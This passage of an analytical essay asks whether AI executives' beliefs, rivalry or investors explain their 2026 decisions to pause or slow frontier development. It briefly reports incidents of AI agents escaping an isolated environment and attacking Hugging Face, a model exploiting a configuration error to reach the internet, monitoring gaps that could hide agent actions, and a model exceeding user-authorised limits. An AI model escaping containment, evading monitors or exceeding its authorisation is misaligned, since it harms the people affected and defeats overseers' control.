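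Toner made the most extreme remark of that week. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that executives told the board that removing Altman could destroy OpenAI, and that Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a similar remark. He may have been one of the newspaper's sources, so the two accounts may not be independent, but Toner very probably said something like this.

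Toner was willing to give up OpenAI, a company worth tens of billions of dollars, for the sake of its stated purpose. Out of context this sounds like fanaticism, but she was following the company's charter as written. The charter said that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, and it committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Toner is not known for talking about AI as a god. Strong commitment to a mission can evidently lead someone to stop as well as to press on, and it doesn't require religious language.

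Toner and Sutskever failed to keep Altman out. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", but hundreds of them threatened to quit unless Altman came back. The employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Within days Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and the board reinstated Altman. The revolt changed who made later decisions, since Toner soon left the board and Sutskever resigned the following spring.

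### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A change in Amodei's beliefs is a poor explanation, because he had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers of AI, only a month earlier. The new policy made caution depend on how close the nearest rival was, as the rivalry hypothesis predicts.

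Both leading companies changed direction after the summer. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not find out until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

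On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He said he had thought a pause pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two now would give researchers something useful to examine.

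Unlike a fixed doctrine, this reasoning changes with the evidence. He wanted to go more slowly even though he still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Under the formula for waiting, those views are consistent if he thought the extra time would make AI much safer.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. A few days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

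OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days. Later that month the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

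OpenAI may have made a more expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. A company that put speed first might have released it anyway, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold it back. Customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face attack another public failure could have cost OpenAI more than a delay.

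### The second round in November

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of building it) from November to January. He said the company needed the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work and more than 100 others would follow.

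The delay was real but limited. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei called his measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had released two new models earlier in the month, and Actualno's Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says both Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching frontier models after September.

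A six-week delay is also easy to justify. About seven million people, or 0.09% of humanity, die in that time. Even if AI could have saved all of them, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 24.9% and had no other downside. Almost anyone who took the danger seriously would accept that trade, including someone who expected AI to bring a paradise.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman admitted that he was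 not naturally inclined to support limits, writing, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

A person for whom superintelligence was a sacred value would find it hard to say he would give it up. But OpenAI has not had to sacrifice anything for the promise so far, because it has not had to choose between control and superintelligence. The September pause is better evidence. OpenAI says it came at a "real competitive cost", though the company has an interest in saying so.

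Some employees wanted their leaders to go much further. An Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) says that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees work with the same systems as their chief executives and mostly share the expectation that AI will transform the world. If the executives do not want to stop, their jobs may explain the difference better than their beliefs about AGI do. The worried employees may also think the risk is higher than the executives do.

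### Conduct and religious language

If religious language were a sign of recklessness, the leaders who use it should have been the slowest to brake in 2026.

| Leader | Religious language | Stated risk | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Uses it | No figure, but in 2015 said AI would "most likely" end the world | Backed a slower pace, and OpenAI paused training |
| Musk | Uses it | Up to 20% | Backed a slower pace |
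| Amodei | Rejects it | 25% | Led the call, and Anthropic delayed a model |
| Zuckerberg | Rejects it | No well-known figure | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown |
| Mensch | Rejects it | Often calls warnings of extreme risk a distraction | Dismissed such warnings in February |

Both leaders who talk about AI in religious terms supported a slowdown. Of the three who reject such talk, only Amodei did, and he went furthest of the five. A leader's estimate of the danger therefore predicts his position on slowing down better than his vocabulary does. Arthur Mensch, who objects that talk of AGI is about creating God, stated his position in February, before the summer's incidents, and may have changed his mind since.

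All five run companies that build advanced AI, so the table compares degrees of caution among people who have decided to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also ahead of Meta and Mistral, and a company that is ahead loses less from a rule that slows everyone down. This explanation fits Musk less well, because xAI has also been trying to catch up, but endorsing a slowdown committed him to very little. Punto Informatico points out that in 2023, while setting up xAI, he had already signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research.

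### Revenue and investors

In January 2026 Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI the "trap", according to Quartz. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share offering that UA.News calls the largest in history. Altman testified that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure because nothing else could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Chief executives who raise such sums have obligations to investors, whether or not they expect AGI to bring paradise.

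If the leaders cared only about money, however, they would have slowed down only if it was profitable, and it may have been. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had been below their offer price the week before but rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, because shares move for many reasons. But investors didn't punish the company, so a profit-seeking executive could have made the same announcement.

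David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei wants rules only big companies can afford to follow. The charge is weaker because Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier developers, but the rules could still keep a start-up from becoming one.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain by money alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Delaying a very large share sale is usually expensive, but investigators and senators were asking about the Hugging Face attack at the time, so OpenAI might have wanted to wait for a better price.

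### China and the careless rival

Leaders most often defend building AI by saying that someone worse would build it first. Musk testified that he helped start OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Amodei writes that if his company did not build AI, it might leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Vice President JD Vance made the same argument for the country in 2025, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

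This explanation fits much of the record, including Anthropic's February policy, Hassabis's reported complaint, and the repeated requests by leaders who say they want to slow down for a law that would bind their competitors too. If it is right, believers and unbelievers would act the same way, as long as they thought the technology was powerful and their rivals could build it.

But each founder judges for himself who the worse builder would be, and each decides it is someone else. OpenAI's lawyer suggested at the trial that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else had control, according to Axios. Musk told the court that people who want to make money from AI must not be the ones who build it, and then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. The judge remarked, outside the jury's hearing, that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

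Asking laboratory leaders whether they would stop if everyone else did would separate fear of rivals from hope for what AI will bring. A leader who builds AI only because others would do it worse should say yes. In the second part of his essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A worldwide pause would address only the first reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not.

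If that is right, rivalry doesn't fully explain Amodei's behavior, and his hopes affect how much risk he accepts. Those hopes need not be religious. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Fortune (2025) reports that he attributes both his urgency and his warnings partly to his father's death. That history gives him an ordinary reason to think that delay leads to deaths, and any hospital researcher might think the same.

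Amodei also promises that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't. This is a serious weakness, because a leader with great hopes and a lot of money at stake has strong reasons not to notice.

### Why a few leaders cannot isolate a cause

Even a full account of these decisions could not show how much belief contributed to them, because there are too few leaders. Suppose two of five leaders used religious language and exactly those two refused to slow down, a pattern the real record does not have. There are ten ways to pick two people out of five, so that match would occur by chance one time in ten.

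The leaders are also too similar to show how believing in AGI affects their decisions. Almost everyone who starts a company to build AGI already believes that it is possible, important and fairly near. To measure the effect of that belief, a researcher would need to compare them with leaders who lack it but have the same money, rivals and technology. Mensch comes closest because he says he doesn't believe in AGI, but he runs a smaller company in another country with different investors.

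Competition then removes some of the people who would have acted differently, much as Shane Legg predicted for groups that put safety first. Axios reported that by June 2025 at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, and Coxon has since done the same. Those who stay and rise to the top are more likely to be comfortable with the risk. Because the bold believers are the ones still in charge, an observer could mistakenly conclude that belief in AGI makes people bold.

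Following one leader over time avoids part of this problem, because his character and basic beliefs about AI stay much the same while other things change. Amodei accepted a weaker pledge in February and called for a slowdown in September. He believed throughout that AI would be immensely powerful, so that belief can't explain the change by itself. The Hugging Face attack, faster progress and pressure from employees came in between, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each mattered.

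Musk's lawsuit revealed Sutskever's private memos, and the complaint that four non-profits filed in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX companies may eventually force executives to disclose how they discussed the risks among themselves. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its rivals may not have waited, so a second delay would probably cost more than the first and would be better evidence that fear of the technology can outweigh money.
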